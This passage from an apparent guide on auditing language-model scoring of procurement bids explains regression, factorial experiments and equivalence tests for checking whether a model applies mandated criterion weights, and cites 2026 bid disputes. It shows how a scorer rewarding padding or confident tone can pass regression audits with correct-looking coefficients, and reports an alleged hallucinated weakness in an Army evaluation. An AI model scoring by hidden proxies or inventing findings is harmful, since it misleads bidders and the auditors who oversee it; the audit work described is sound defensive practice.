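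If the software only multiplies and adds, the first three bids and a bid that scores zero on every criterion are enough to establish every weight. But software can contain exceptions that these four bids might not reveal, such as a rule that treats very low prices differently. With three criteria and whole-number scores from 0 to 100, there are 101³ = 1,030,301 possible combinations, few enough for an ordinary computer to test them all.

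Even that would miss an exception that depends on something other than the sub-scores, such as the date of submission. To find one, the auditor has to read the code. An award may have been made with an earlier version of the program, and checking the current version doesn't show whether the earlier one was correct. The auditor therefore needs to know which version ran on the day, who changed it afterwards and why, and should run the same test cases on each version.

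### The evaluators' reasons

An evaluator's written reasons can show faults that the scores alone do not. The evaluator may have marked a bid down for lacking something not requested in the notice, or praised one bidder for a feature and ignored the same feature in another's bid.

Trax's second complaint was about management structure. The Army had praised Southwest Range for having few layers of approval, and Trax said that it had even fewer, citing the smaller number of hours in its management office. The GAO compared the organisation charts. At Southwest Range, every department doing the substantive work reported directly to the programme manager, while several of Trax's went through a deputy first. The charts supported the Army's stated reason, which concerned layers of approval and not the size of the office.

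In these cases the GAO checks whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the stated criteria, but does not score the proposals again. It can do this only if the agency recorded its reasons, and missing reasons can be enough to stop a contract. In *Eleit Technology v United States*, decided in January 2026, the US Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order because the technical evaluation contained too little explanation for a court to review it (Perry, 2026, *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*).

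Mondaq's *Successful procurement challenge against the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority* explains that the English court tested the reasons the authority gave bidders when it announced the result. The authority could not defend a score with different reasons that came to light later. A language model can produce a new explanation for an old score at any time, but if courts apply this rule to models, an agency will be able to rely only on the explanation it gave at the time.

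### When a model gives the score

An auditor cannot recalculate the total from an overall-score model because the model produces no sub-scores. In the running example, the file for bid A would contain only a total of 61.5. The auditor could ask independent evaluators to score the bid. Suppose they give it sub-scores of 80, 50 and 60, for a lawful total of 67. The auditor still could not tell whether the 5.5-point gap came from a difference in weights.

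A model that applied the mandated weights correctly but scored A's quality at 69 instead of 80 would also return 34.5 + 15 + 12 = 61.5. If it scored bid B's quality at 55 instead of 60, it would return 27.5 + 24 + 12 = 63.5, again matching the faulty scorer. Both totals, and the wrong winner, could therefore result from correct weights and lower quality scores. This doubt does not arise with a written formula, because the file records the quality score the evaluators gave each bid.

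Tracing still partly works. If the model lists strengths and weaknesses, the auditor can look each one up in the application, just as the GAO looked up the 97%, and this will catch invented facts. But the auditor can't trace a finding through to the points, so they can't tell whether an invented weakness lowered a bidder's score by ten points or not at all.

Auditors also lose most of their test cases with known answers. Nobody can say in advance what total a new 4,000-word proposal should get, and there are far too many possible proposals to test them all. Some cases still have clear answers. A bid that fails a mandatory requirement should be excluded, and two identical bids should get the same total, or nearly so if the model's output varies from run to run. An auditor can also predict how far the total should move when one quality of a bid changes by a known amount, even without knowing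 the correct total.

Reading the code is still worthwhile, although the weight of 0.35 on quality appears nowhere in it. The auditor can check the prompt, the model version, the settings and what the software does with the model's answer. These checks would catch a prompt that contains last year's weights, or a program that cuts off long proposals before the chapter on the environment. If a vendor supplies the model, the agency also has to find out when the vendor changes it, because an update can alter the scoring even if the agency's code stays the same.

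The reasons are the easiest part to obtain but the hardest to rely on, because a language model will readily write a page of justification for each bid, and that text need not describe what produced the score. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation warns that AI could come to drive the evaluation of proposals even when no one in government can later reconstruct why the winner won. It argues that US administrative law assumes a human understands the basis for a decision and can explain it.

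### The American disputes of 2026

Salient and Trax both alleged that AI had evaluated their bids, but neither allegation has yet led to a ruling on whether that was lawful.

In a footnote to its January 2026 decision, the GAO dismissed Salient's allegation that the agency had relied on AI instead of its own evaluators. The agency had answered that "human evaluators" assessed the bids, and Salient's later comments did not respond to this, so the GAO treated the allegation as abandoned. It never decided whether the agency had used AI or would have been allowed to. The law firm Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* suggests that Salient dropped the allegation because it lacked the information to support it.

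The GAO denied Trax's protest in May 2026, in a decision that does not mention AI. In late July the company sued in the Court of Federal Claims and asked for a new evaluation. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, Trax now says that the mistaken weakness was a "classic AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a model generates as if it were fact. Trax argues that removing the weakness could have changed the result, given the price difference of $29.4 million. The Army declined to comment. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

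Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that, according to the Army, the official who made the final choice did not use AI to evaluate proposals. Trax says that the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did, and that the official simply adopted the board's findings. If both are right, AI could have influenced the decision through the board's findings, even though the official did not use it.

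The error is weak evidence that a model wrote the finding. Trax's proposal did mention mirroring, though in another section, and a hurried human reader could have made the same mistake. Even proof that a model wrote the finding would reveal little about how the Army weighed its criteria, because the solicitation described their relative importance only in words, and one false finding under one subfactor is compatible with any set of weights. Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, expects that the Army may have to hand over information about its use of AI if the suit survives a motion to dismiss.

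Bidders have few other ways to get such information. *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests that losing bidders check their feedback for signs of AI use, such as repetitive phrasing, generic criticism and descriptions that misstate the proposal. A misstatement is worth pursuing whoever wrote it. Repetitive phrasing and generic criticism are poor evidence of AI use, since human evaluators also write that a proposal "lacks sufficient detail". David Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman, told reporters that few civilian agencies classify AI in bid evaluation as "high-impact", so the rest have either not adopted the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses or not disclosed them.

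In October 2026, industry and legal experts urged the FAR Council, which oversees the federal acquisition rules, to set standards for AI in procurement, Federal News Network reported. Agencies still have a general duty to evaluate bids rationally, but a violation is harder for a bidder to prove without a specific rule. Alan Chvotkin, another lawyer who commented on the Trax case, wants solicitations to state whether and where an agency will use AI and how people will check the AI's recommendations.

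An auditor would learn from disclosure that there is a model to test, but would also need records. Burr & Forman describe a solicitation in which the AI tool that first reviews the proposals is "an output-only system" and none of the report data is saved. A bidder excluded because of an error at that stage would have no records for tracing it. National Law Review predicts disputes over whether agencies kept the prompts, the AI-generated summaries and the evaluators' exchanges with the system. To test the weights, an auditor would also want the model version, its settings, the exact text it received and every total it returned, including any that a person later changed.

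## Estimating the weights from past scores

The cheapest test of the weights needs only a log of old applications with the totals the model gave them, plus sub-scores from independent evaluators. The auditor looks for the weights that best turn those sub-scores into the model's totals. This is linear regression, which any statistics program can do. For the running example, the equation is

T = b₀ + b₁Q + b₂P + b₃E + e

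where T is the model's total and Q, P and E are the sub-scores for quality, price and environment. The residual, e, is whatever the sub-scores leave unexplained. Regression chooses the values of b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible.

The coefficient b₁ estimates the measured weight of quality, so the auditor compares it with 0.50. The constant b₀ includes any uniform shift, such as the 50 points that a scorer adds after halving the lawful total.

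The standard error of an estimated weight is the typical size of the error that comes from using a limited number of bids. When the criteria are uncorrelated, it is roughly s / (σ√n), where s is the standard deviation of the residuals, σ is the standard deviation of the criterion's sub-scores and n is the number of bids. With s = 2.6, σ = 15 and 400 bids, it is 2.6 / (15 × 20), or about 0.009. The estimate falls within two standard errors of the true weight about 95% of the time, so the margin of error is about 0.017, just inside the tolerance of 0.02. With 100 bids the margin doubles to 0.035, and even an estimate of exactly 0.50 would not be enough to confirm that the weight is within tolerance.

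The fit, usually written R², is the share of the variation in totals that the sub-scores explain, from 0 to 1. A low fit can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the estimated weights. *Autorubric* (2026) used regression to estimate the points that exam markers had given for each criterion. On three of four questions, the fit was at least 0.985 and the estimated weights were close to 1 or 2 points. On the fourth, the weights looked just as plausible, but the fit was only 0.542, partly because 13 students had received full marks despite being recorded as meeting none of the criteria.

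### What the method found about people

Psychologists developed this test to study human judges. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) trace it to a 1955 article by Kenneth Hammond and call it judgement analysis. Stewart (2022) treats "policy capturing" as another name for it. A judge rates many cases described by the same features, or "cues", and a regression estimates how much each cue counts. *Determinants of linear judgment* writes the rating as a weighted sum of cues plus an error, the same equation as above. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues that the raw coefficient is the best index of importance because it does not change with the correlations among the cues. This view agrees with reading legal weights as coefficients.

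Researchers also asked judges what weights they thought they had used. An influential 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein reported that those answers differed seriously from the fitted weights. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, argued that this conclusion was no longer justified, if it ever had been, and cited many newer studies in which the two sets of weights agreed well.

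The best recent evidence suggests that people can report their own weights fairly accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Other people who saw the same choices were worse at estimating the weights, so the choosers probably had some direct insight into their own decisions.

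Even so, a panel's sincere account of its weights can't replace the test. Correlations of this size leave far more room for error than 0.02, and a correlation ignores the size of the gaps. John and Edwards point out that the weights 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with 0.5001 and 0.4999. (Whether language models can report their own weights is a separate question.)

### Weights fitted to language models

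In *JudgeProfile*, the largest study of this kind on language models, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses to the same query. Each model chose the better response overall and judged which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or correctness. The researchers then fitted weights that predicted a model's overall choices from its attribute judgements, using logistic regression, which predicts a choice between two options instead of a number of points.

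One study checked whether the weights were stable by fitting them separately on two halves of the data. For the 19 models in this analysis, reliability ranged from 0.911 to 0.986, where 1 would be perfect. But the mean correlation between different models' weights was only 0.609. When the researchers fitted all the models' choices to one shared set of attribute judgements, the correlation was 0.575, so differences in how the models judged the responses do not fully explain the differences in their weights.

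An agency that replaces its model may therefore change the criterion weights too, even if it keeps the same prompt. The stability of the weights lets an auditor measure them, but like consistent scores, it is not evidence that the weights are lawful.

Cao and colleagues also gave four models a rubric that named six important attributes. With the rubric, all four agreed more often with the reference answers, and the fitted weights of three moved closer to the weights that best predicted those answers. The fitted weights of the fourth, Qwen3.5-4B, moved further away, even though its agreement rose from 63.8% to 66.8%.

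The coefficients of a logistic regression fitted to choices have no fixed scale, so an auditor with an archive that records only winners can estimate the ratios between the criterion weights but not the number of points each criterion is worth. Cao and colleagues used a version that pulls large coefficients towards zero. That adjustment is sensible with 87 overlapping attributes, but an auditor who wants to compare three coefficients with 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 should leave it out.

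A simpler check is to measure only how much of the variation in a model's overall verdicts its own criterion scores can explain, which *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) calls "schematic adherence". It ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. At 0.10, the criterion scores reveal almost nothing about how the model reached its verdicts. A high figure is less informative, because a model's verdicts can closely follow its criterion scores even when it gives the criteria the wrong weights.

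### How a proxy hides behind correct coefficients

Regression can also return the right weights for a model that breaks the rules. The faulty scorer computes

T = 0.35Q + 0.30P + 0.10E + 0.25L

where L is the length index. Suppose that length follows quality and environment as in the archive described earlier, but now only loosely:

L = 0.6Q + 0.4E + u

Here u is the part of a bid's length that has nothing to do with any criterion, because some people write more than others. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

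T = (0.35 + 0.15)Q + 0.30P + (0.10 + 0.10)E + 0.25u
= 0.50Q + 0.30P + 0.20E + 0.25u

The regression omits length, so 0.25u goes into the residual. Since u is uncorrelated with the sub-scores, the estimated coefficients are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, apart from sampling error. The scorer therefore passes the test on all three weights even though it rewards padding.

The model's use of length would not be obvious from the regression's fit either. Suppose the three sub-scores and length all have variance σ², and the criteria are uncorrelated. The sub-scores explain (0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20²)σ² = 0.38σ² of the variance in totals. Quality and environment account for 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 of the variance in length, which leaves 0.48σ² for u. The residual variance is therefore 0.25² × 0.48σ² = 0.03σ², and R² is 0.38 / 0.41, or about 0.93, which most auditors would consider a good fit.

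Only the calculation of the fit requires the criteria to be uncorrelated. The coefficients are the same regardless of how the criteria correlate with one another, as long as u is unrelated to all of them.

The example depends on the pattern in length. If length rises by a points for each point of quality, the quality coefficient is 0.35 + 0.25a, which is within 0.02 of the mandated weight only when a is between 0.52 and 0.68. Similarly, length must rise by between 0.32 and 0.48 points for each point of environment. Outside these ranges the scorer fails the test, though the auditor may blame the weights and never suspect length. A match may be less of a coincidence than it seems if the model was trained on lawful past totals. If such a model gave good bids too little credit on average, training would push it to make up the difference, which it could do by rewarding length.

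A high correlation with lawful totals is even weaker evidence. The faulty scorer's totals correlate with them at 0.96, and a scorer that gave each criterion a weight of one third would still reach 0.94. In a similar example with four criteria from John and Edwards, equal weights produce totals that correlate at 0.944 with the correct ones. They warn against concluding that weights hardly matter. Serious contenders usually beat each other on different criteria, as bids A and B do, and the choice of weights then affects the result much more.

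### Adding the suspected proxy

If the auditor suspects length, the remedy is to measure it and add it to the equation:

T = b₀ + b₁Q + b₂P + b₃E + b₄L + e

The regression now returns the faulty formula's weights, 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25. It can recover them because some bids are longer or shorter than their quality and environment would predict. The standard error for length is roughly s / (σᵤ√n), where σᵤ is the standard deviation of u. If the sub-scores have a standard deviation of 15, σᵤ is about 10.4. If the model's totals also vary randomly by about 2 points (s = 2), the standard error with 400 bids is about 0.01, so 0.25 is clearly distinguishable from zero. If σᵤ were only 1, the standard error would be 0.10, and the true weight could be anything from about 0.05 to 0.45. If quality and environment predicted every bid's length exactly, the regression would have no unique answer.

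*NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to test for racial bias in grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH reviewers score each application from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria and give it an overall score. The study compared Black applicants with white applicants matched on characteristics such as career stage and area of science. Black applicants' overall scores were 0.466 points worse on average. Controlling for the criterion scores reduced the gap to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.017.

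The regression showed almost no sign that reviewers penalised Black applicants when they combined the criteria. But Black applicants had received worse scores on all five criteria, and the regression could not show whether those scores were fair. Similarly, a coefficient of zero on length shows only that length doesn't affect how the sub-scores are combined into a total, and length may still affect the sub-scores themselves.

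The sub-scores should come from independent evaluators, because a regression on the model's own sub-scores can miss a length bias. If the model inflates its sub-scores for length and ordinary code then applies the weights, the regression will return those weights (0.50, 0.30 and 0.20), with a perfect fit and no effect of length. The evaluators should not see the model's totals, which could influence them.

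### When the evaluators are wrong

Mistakes by independent evaluators can make a model that follows the law appear to break it. Suppose 80% of the variance in the evaluators' quality scores reflects real differences in quality and the rest is random error. The estimated quality coefficient then shrinks to 80% of its true value, so a model that gives quality exactly the prescribed weight of 0.50 appears to give it 0.40.

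Adding length to the regression makes the mistake look like misconduct, because length is a second, indirect measure of quality and it compensates for the errors in the first. The table shows the results when price and environment scores are exact and length follows the same pattern as before.

| Scorer | Regression includes | Quality | Price | Environment | Length | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
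| Faulty, exact sub-scores | Criteria only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.93 |
| Faulty, exact sub-scores | Criteria and length | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Lawful, noisy quality scores | Criteria only | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.87 |
| Lawful, noisy quality scores | Criteria and length | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

With length included, the lawful model has the same quality coefficient as the faulty one and seems to reward length, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that it is faulty too.

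Averaging several evaluators' scores reduces the error, but a reliable average can require many evaluators. If the scores of any two evaluators correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k evaluators is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The scores of the UK grant reviewers studied by Thelwall and colleagues correlated at only about 0.24. At that correlation, a reliability of 0.8 would require 13 evaluators per application. Evaluators may agree more closely on a single, well-defined criterion than on an overall score. The auditor should have at least two people score a sample independently, estimate the reliability and correct for it. When the criteria are uncorrelated and the regression leaves out length, the correction is to divide the estimated weight by the reliability, here 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50.

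### Correlated criteria and incomplete archives

Strong applicants tend to be strong on several criteria at once, which makes the weights harder to separate. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) examined 71,651 NIH applications in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*. The overall score runs from 10 to 90, and again low scores are better. The NIH lets reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit, so there were no mandated weights to compare with.

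| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.84 | 7.6 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 1.4 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| Environment | 0.44 | −0.2 |

With the other criteria held fixed, a better research environment went with a very slightly worse overall score. Scores for environment still correlate at 0.44 with the overall score, because good environments tend to have good investigators (the two criteria correlate at 0.75). An auditor who relied on simple correlations would have credited the environment with influence it did not have.

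Eblen and colleagues had enough applications to estimate each coefficient to within about 0.1. Smaller archives give less precise estimates, and so do correlated criteria. If two criteria correlate at 0.75, the standard errors of their coefficients are about 1.5 times as large as they would be without the correlation, so the auditor needs about 2.3 times as many applications for the same precision.

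The archive should also include every application the model scored. If it holds only those whose totals passed a cut-off, the estimated coefficients will usually be too small. A low-quality application gets into such an archive only if something else raised its total, so low quality goes together with high residuals.

The auditor should also fit each version of the model separately. If one version gave quality a weight of 0.60 and the next gave it 0.40, a single fit to equal numbers of similar bids from each would estimate 0.50. This problem is worse in archives of human scores. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026), differences in how strongly individual assessors responded to a paper's characteristics accounted for 49% of the variation in ratings.

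### Scales and curves

The meaning of a coefficient depends on the scale. If a model had given Ipsos 2.07 extra points for its price lead over TNS Dimarso in the Flemish tender, the implied price weight would be 0.30 on the proportional scale, where the lead is 6.9, and 0.04 on the straight-line scale, where the lead is 51. The auditor therefore has to use the conversion in the notice.

Models may also use less of the scale than people do. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), the language model's scores varied less than human scores on nearly every trait. If a model squeezes all its totals towards the middle, every coefficient shrinks by the same proportion but the ratios between coefficients stay the same, so those ratios are worth reporting too.

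If a criterion barely varies, its weight is hard to estimate. Halving the spread of a criterion doubles the standard error of its coefficient. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a rubric that gave full marks for spelling whenever errors stayed below 1% of the words. Every rating in its LLM group reached that maximum, so no regression on those ratings could estimate the weight of spelling. The problem is milder in *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award*, where reviewers used only part of the nine-point scale for four of the five criteria.

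The equation also assumes that each point of quality adds the same amount to the total score. Suppose a model adds 0.75 points for each point of quality up to 60 and 0.25 for each point above that. If quality scores are spread evenly on both sides of 60, the regression returns the average, 0.50. But bid A scores 80 on quality and bid B scores 60, so A's lead adds 5 points instead of 10. B's lead on price still adds 9, so B wins even though every coefficient is correct.

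The auditor can find such a bend by plotting the residuals against quality. Here they would be highest near 60 and fall on both sides. The auditor can also fit low-quality and high-quality bids separately, or add squares and products of the sub-scores to the equation. The products show whether one criterion's weight depends on the score for another. At the NIH, Eblen and colleagues found that applications that were good on both approach and significance did better than the separate effects would predict. Human choices are often not linear either. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, only 40% of participants used the weighted sum of all attributes.

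### What residuals can reveal

Residuals are also the best place to look for a proxy nobody has thought of yet. In the running example, bid A loses 5.5 points and bid B loses 2.5 because they are shorter than the pattern predicts, and these losses appear as negative residuals. If the auditor sorts the archive by residual, the bids at the top will tend to be long and those at the bottom short.

A plot of the residuals against length shows a clear correlation of about 0.69. The slope is only 0.12 because the regression has already attributed part of length's effect to the criteria. The plot can therefore suggest that length affects the scores, but the auditor has to add length to the regression to get the correct figure of 0.25.

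The same plots work for any recorded feature, such as the number of tables, the size of the firm or the date of submission. But testing many features produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent features that have no effect on the score have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. A simple precaution is to look for suspicious features in one half of the archive and test them in the other half.

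A large residual doesn't prove that the model is using a proxy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple rules to bail decisions and found that between 2% and 33% of each judge's cases remained unexplainable. It attributes such inconsistencies largely to gaps in information and record-keeping, and less to deliberate arbitrariness. An auditor should read the applications with the largest residuals before deciding what caused them, because the model may be rewarding a real strength that the evaluators missed.

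The auditor cannot plot a proxy that nobody has recorded. Suppose the model gives higher scores to bids with a confident tone, and tone varies with quality and environment as length does in the example. The coefficients are again 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 with a fit of 0.93, and the residuals look like ordinary disagreement between the model and the evaluators. More bids of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not reveal the proxy. To detect it, the auditor has to measure tone or change a bid's tone without changing its merits.

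## Measuring the weights by changing applications under control

An auditor who can submit applications to the scorer doesn't have to wait for an archive in which the right features happen to vary. They can write the applications themselves. Suppose the auditor prepares bids with a quality of 40 or 80 and a length of 40 or 80, in every combination, while price and environment average 60 in each group. The faulty scorer from the running example returns these average totals:

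| | Length 40 | Length 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 40 | 48 | 58 |
| Quality 80 | 62 | 72 |

In an archive where good bids tend to be long, most bids resemble those that score 48 or 72. The auditor can't easily tell how much of the 24-point difference comes from quality and how much from length. The full table shows that quality adds 14 points at either length, and length adds 10 points at either quality.

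A factorial design includes every combination of the chosen levels. In such a design, long and short bids have the same average quality, price and environmental performance, so only length can explain the difference between their average total scores.

The design also gives some protection against proxies that nobody has thought of. Suppose the scorer gives points for a confident tone instead of length. If the auditor improves a bid's technical plan without changing its tone, the total rises by 0.35 points for each point of quality, not the 0.50 that a regression on past scores would give. The measured weights on the three criteria add up to 0.75 instead of 1. The auditor then knows that the scorer gives quality and environment too little weight, even without knowing what has replaced them.

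### Building the applications

The auditor first chooses which features to vary, which should include every criterion and every suspected proxy, and then picks levels for each. Levels that are far apart make an effect easier to measure, but real bids should be able to reach them. Two levels are not enough to show whether a feature's weight changes across its range. For example, if a scorer's weight on quality drops from 0.75 to 0.25 at a sub-score of 60, raising the sub-score from 40 to 80 still adds 15 + 5 = 20 points, exactly as the law requires. Testing a third level at 60 would reveal the change in weight.

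The auditor writes 16 versions of a real past bid, one for each combination of four features at two levels (2⁴ = 16). A fifth feature doubles that number. Price is the easiest feature to change, but on a proportional scale the auditor has to keep the rivals' prices fixed, because the price sub-score also depends on the cheapest rival. Quality and environment take more work because someone has to write a weak and a strong version of the same technical plan.

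People then have to confirm that each edit changed only its target. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals to see whether changes to length or tone had made the answers worse. Three of them rated each pair on four dimensions. An audit needs a stricter check, in which independent evaluators who don't know which feature the auditor changed score each version on every criterion.

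The evaluators' scores also correct the intended quality levels. If the strong versions average 78 for quality and the weak ones 42, the real change is 36 points, not the intended 40. With a legal weight of 50%, the total should therefore rise by 18 points, not 20. The auditor estimates the weight by dividing the average change in the total by 36. Random mistakes by individual evaluators mostly cancel out in these averages, whereas in a regression on past scores they shrink the estimated weight.

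The scorer should run exactly as it does in a live competition, with the same model version, prompt and settings. Thelwall and colleagues note that language models score academic documents better if one averages several scores and varies the wording of the prompt slightly each time. But an auditor who does this when the agency does not is testing a different scorer. If the model compares bids side by side, each bid has to appear in both positions.

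Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, took this precaution when they had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software. They also varied the order of the attributes. In some of the drug comparisons, they replaced one real attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the thickness of the border on the label. According to their fitted model, it was the main driver of a choice in less than 2% of cases. An auditor can add such an irrelevant feature to check that the experiment doesn't show weights where none exist.

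The auditor estimates the effect of quality by subtracting the average total of the eight low-quality versions from that of the eight high-quality ones, then divides by the 40-point change in quality to get the measured weight. The auditor can also use the same data to estimate interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, length might add 15 points to a strong bid and only 5 to a weak one. The auditor estimates each of those effects from half the data, so estimating the difference between them as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many applications. Testing every possible interaction would also produce false alarms. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) limited its main tests to twelve hypotheses specified in advance, seven on single attributes of a hotel and five on interactions.

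### A large example from hiring

The freelance marketplace Malt ran a large experiment of this kind, reported in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 10,800 profiles of fictitious software developers from attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform and first name. (The listed levels multiply to 21,600, so one attribute with two levels may not have varied independently.) They paired every profile with each of 16 project briefs, for 172,800 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model in use on the platform, rated the probability of hiring from 0 to 10, three times for each pair.

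A regression then compared each profile with a reference candidate who matched the brief in every respect.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience where the brief asks for five | −2.25 |
| No completed projects or ratings on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
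| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic first name | Less than 0.01, not significant |

The weighted sum explained 90% of the variation in scores. A random forest, which can also capture nonlinear effects and interactions, explained 93%. The model's scores were therefore close to a weighted sum, although nobody had given it a formula. This suggests that auditors can describe a language model's scoring well with a few measured weights, at least when applications are as structured as these profiles.

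The prompt prescribed no weights, so the study measured the model's default weights rather than its compliance. No one can judge whether a 2.25-point penalty for inexperience is right until someone decides how large the penalty should be. The figures also depend on which levels of each criterion are compared. The penalty would presumably be smaller for a developer with four years of experience, so the table doesn't show that experience generally matters about three times as much as skills.

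The weights changed when Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank three candidates together. Skills became by far the most important attribute, experience and reputation lost weight, and names and education gained some. An agency that uses a model to rank bids therefore can't rely on an audit in which the same model scored them one at a time.

### The running example

For the contract competition, the auditor varies the three criteria and length between 40 and 80. Apart from random error, the faulty scorer gives these results:

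| Feature | Change in total | Change the law requires | Measured weight | Mandated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 14 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Price | 12 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 4 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Length | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Scores contain random error, so the auditor must decide whether a gap between the measured weight and the lawful one is real. The usual significance test is badly suited to this because it assumes the scorer is lawful unless there is strong evidence against it. Suppose the auditor scores each of the 16 versions once, with random errors of about 5 points. The effect of environment has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the measured effect of 4 is 1.6 standard errors below the lawful 8. That difference is not significant, and the auditor would report no evidence of a problem even though the weight is half what it should be.

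A small experiment can miss almost any fault, so finding no difference does not prove that there is none. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which concerns claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, commits in advance not to treat such a result as proof.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, so the auditor assumes that the weight is outside the tolerance and has to show that it is inside. With a tolerance of 0.05, the quality weight must be above 0.45 and below 0.55. The auditor therefore runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the weight is 0.45 or less and one of the hypothesis that it is 0.55 or more. The scorer passes only if the auditor can reject both. As *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) points out, using the 5% level for each test is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies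 entirely within the tolerance.

The test has three possible results. The model passes if the interval for quality is 0.48 to 0.53 and fails if it is 0.33 to 0.38. An interval of 0.43 to 0.48 crosses the limit, so the auditor needs more data.

The right tolerance depends on the setting. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allowed 3 points on a 100-point scale, because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. That is reasonable for translation research but too large for a contract competition, where one bid can beat another by a single point.

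### How many applications the test needs

The claim for the running example sets a tolerance of 0.02. A first round with a tolerance of 0.05 requires less testing, and the faulty scorer fails even at this looser tolerance.

Over a range of 40 points, a weight error of 0.05 changes the total by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and half of the N scored applications are at each level, the standard error of an effect is

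2 × 5 / √N = 10 / √N

The auditor wants a scorer with exactly the mandated weight to pass 90% of the time. Each one-sided test at the 5% level requires the estimate to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside its limit. A lawful scorer can fail by landing too high or too low, so each kind of failure may happen 5% of the time, which takes another 1.645 standard errors. The 2 points must therefore cover 3.29 standard errors:

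2 = 3.29 × 10 / √N, so N = (3.29 × 10 / 2)² ≈ 271

The next multiple of 16 is 272, which gives 17 scored applications for each combination. The margin of error (half the width of the 90% interval) is then about 0.025. The auditor uses all 272 applications to estimate each of the four weights, so doesn't need a separate set for each feature.

| Change to the plan | Scored applications |
|---|---|
| None | 272 |
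| Tolerance of 0.02 instead of 0.05 | 1,696 |
| Tolerance of 0.02, with levels of 20 and 100 | 432 |
| Tolerance of 0.02, with random errors of 2 points | 272 |
| 90% chance that a lawful scorer passes on all four weights | 384 |

The last row is included because a lawful scorer with a 90% chance of passing each test has only about a 66% chance of passing all four (0.9⁴). The 90% also applies only to a scorer whose weight is exactly right. A scorer that gives quality a weight of 0.48 is within the tolerance, but with 272 applications it would pass the quality test only about 63% of the time.

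### Repeated scores and clusters

The calculation assumes that the 272 errors are independent. They won't be if the auditor writes only 16 texts and has the model score each of them 17 times, because a clumsy sentence in one version affects all 17 of its scores. Suppose such peculiarities of the text account for 20% of the error variance. The 272 scores are then worth only

272 / (1 + 16 × 0.20) ≈ 65

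independent ones. The margin of error doubles to 0.051, which is more than the tolerance, so even a perfect scorer could not pass. Scoring the same texts again barely helps, since the margin would still be 0.046 after an unlimited number of runs.

Repeated scores can add almost no information. Hoffmann and colleagues used a setting that makes the model's output nearly deterministic, and only 2.48% of their pairs received different scores across the three runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, warns that averaging repeated scores makes the result more stable but not more accurate.

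It is better to take 17 different base bids, write all 16 versions of each and score every version once. A base bid's general strengths and weaknesses then affect all its versions equally and cancel out. But the weights themselves may differ from one base bid to another, for example if the model cares more about quality in a bridge than in a catering contract. If the effect of quality varies between base bids with a standard deviation of 3 points, its standard error rises from 0.61 to

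√(0.61² + 3²/17) ≈ 0.95 points

and the margin of error from 0.025 to about 0.04. The remedy is more base bids. The auditor also has to calculate the standard errors by cluster, treating all versions of a base bid as one group. Hoffmann and colleagues did this by project brief, so for some purposes their 172,800 pairs count as 16 observations.

### Edits that should change nothing

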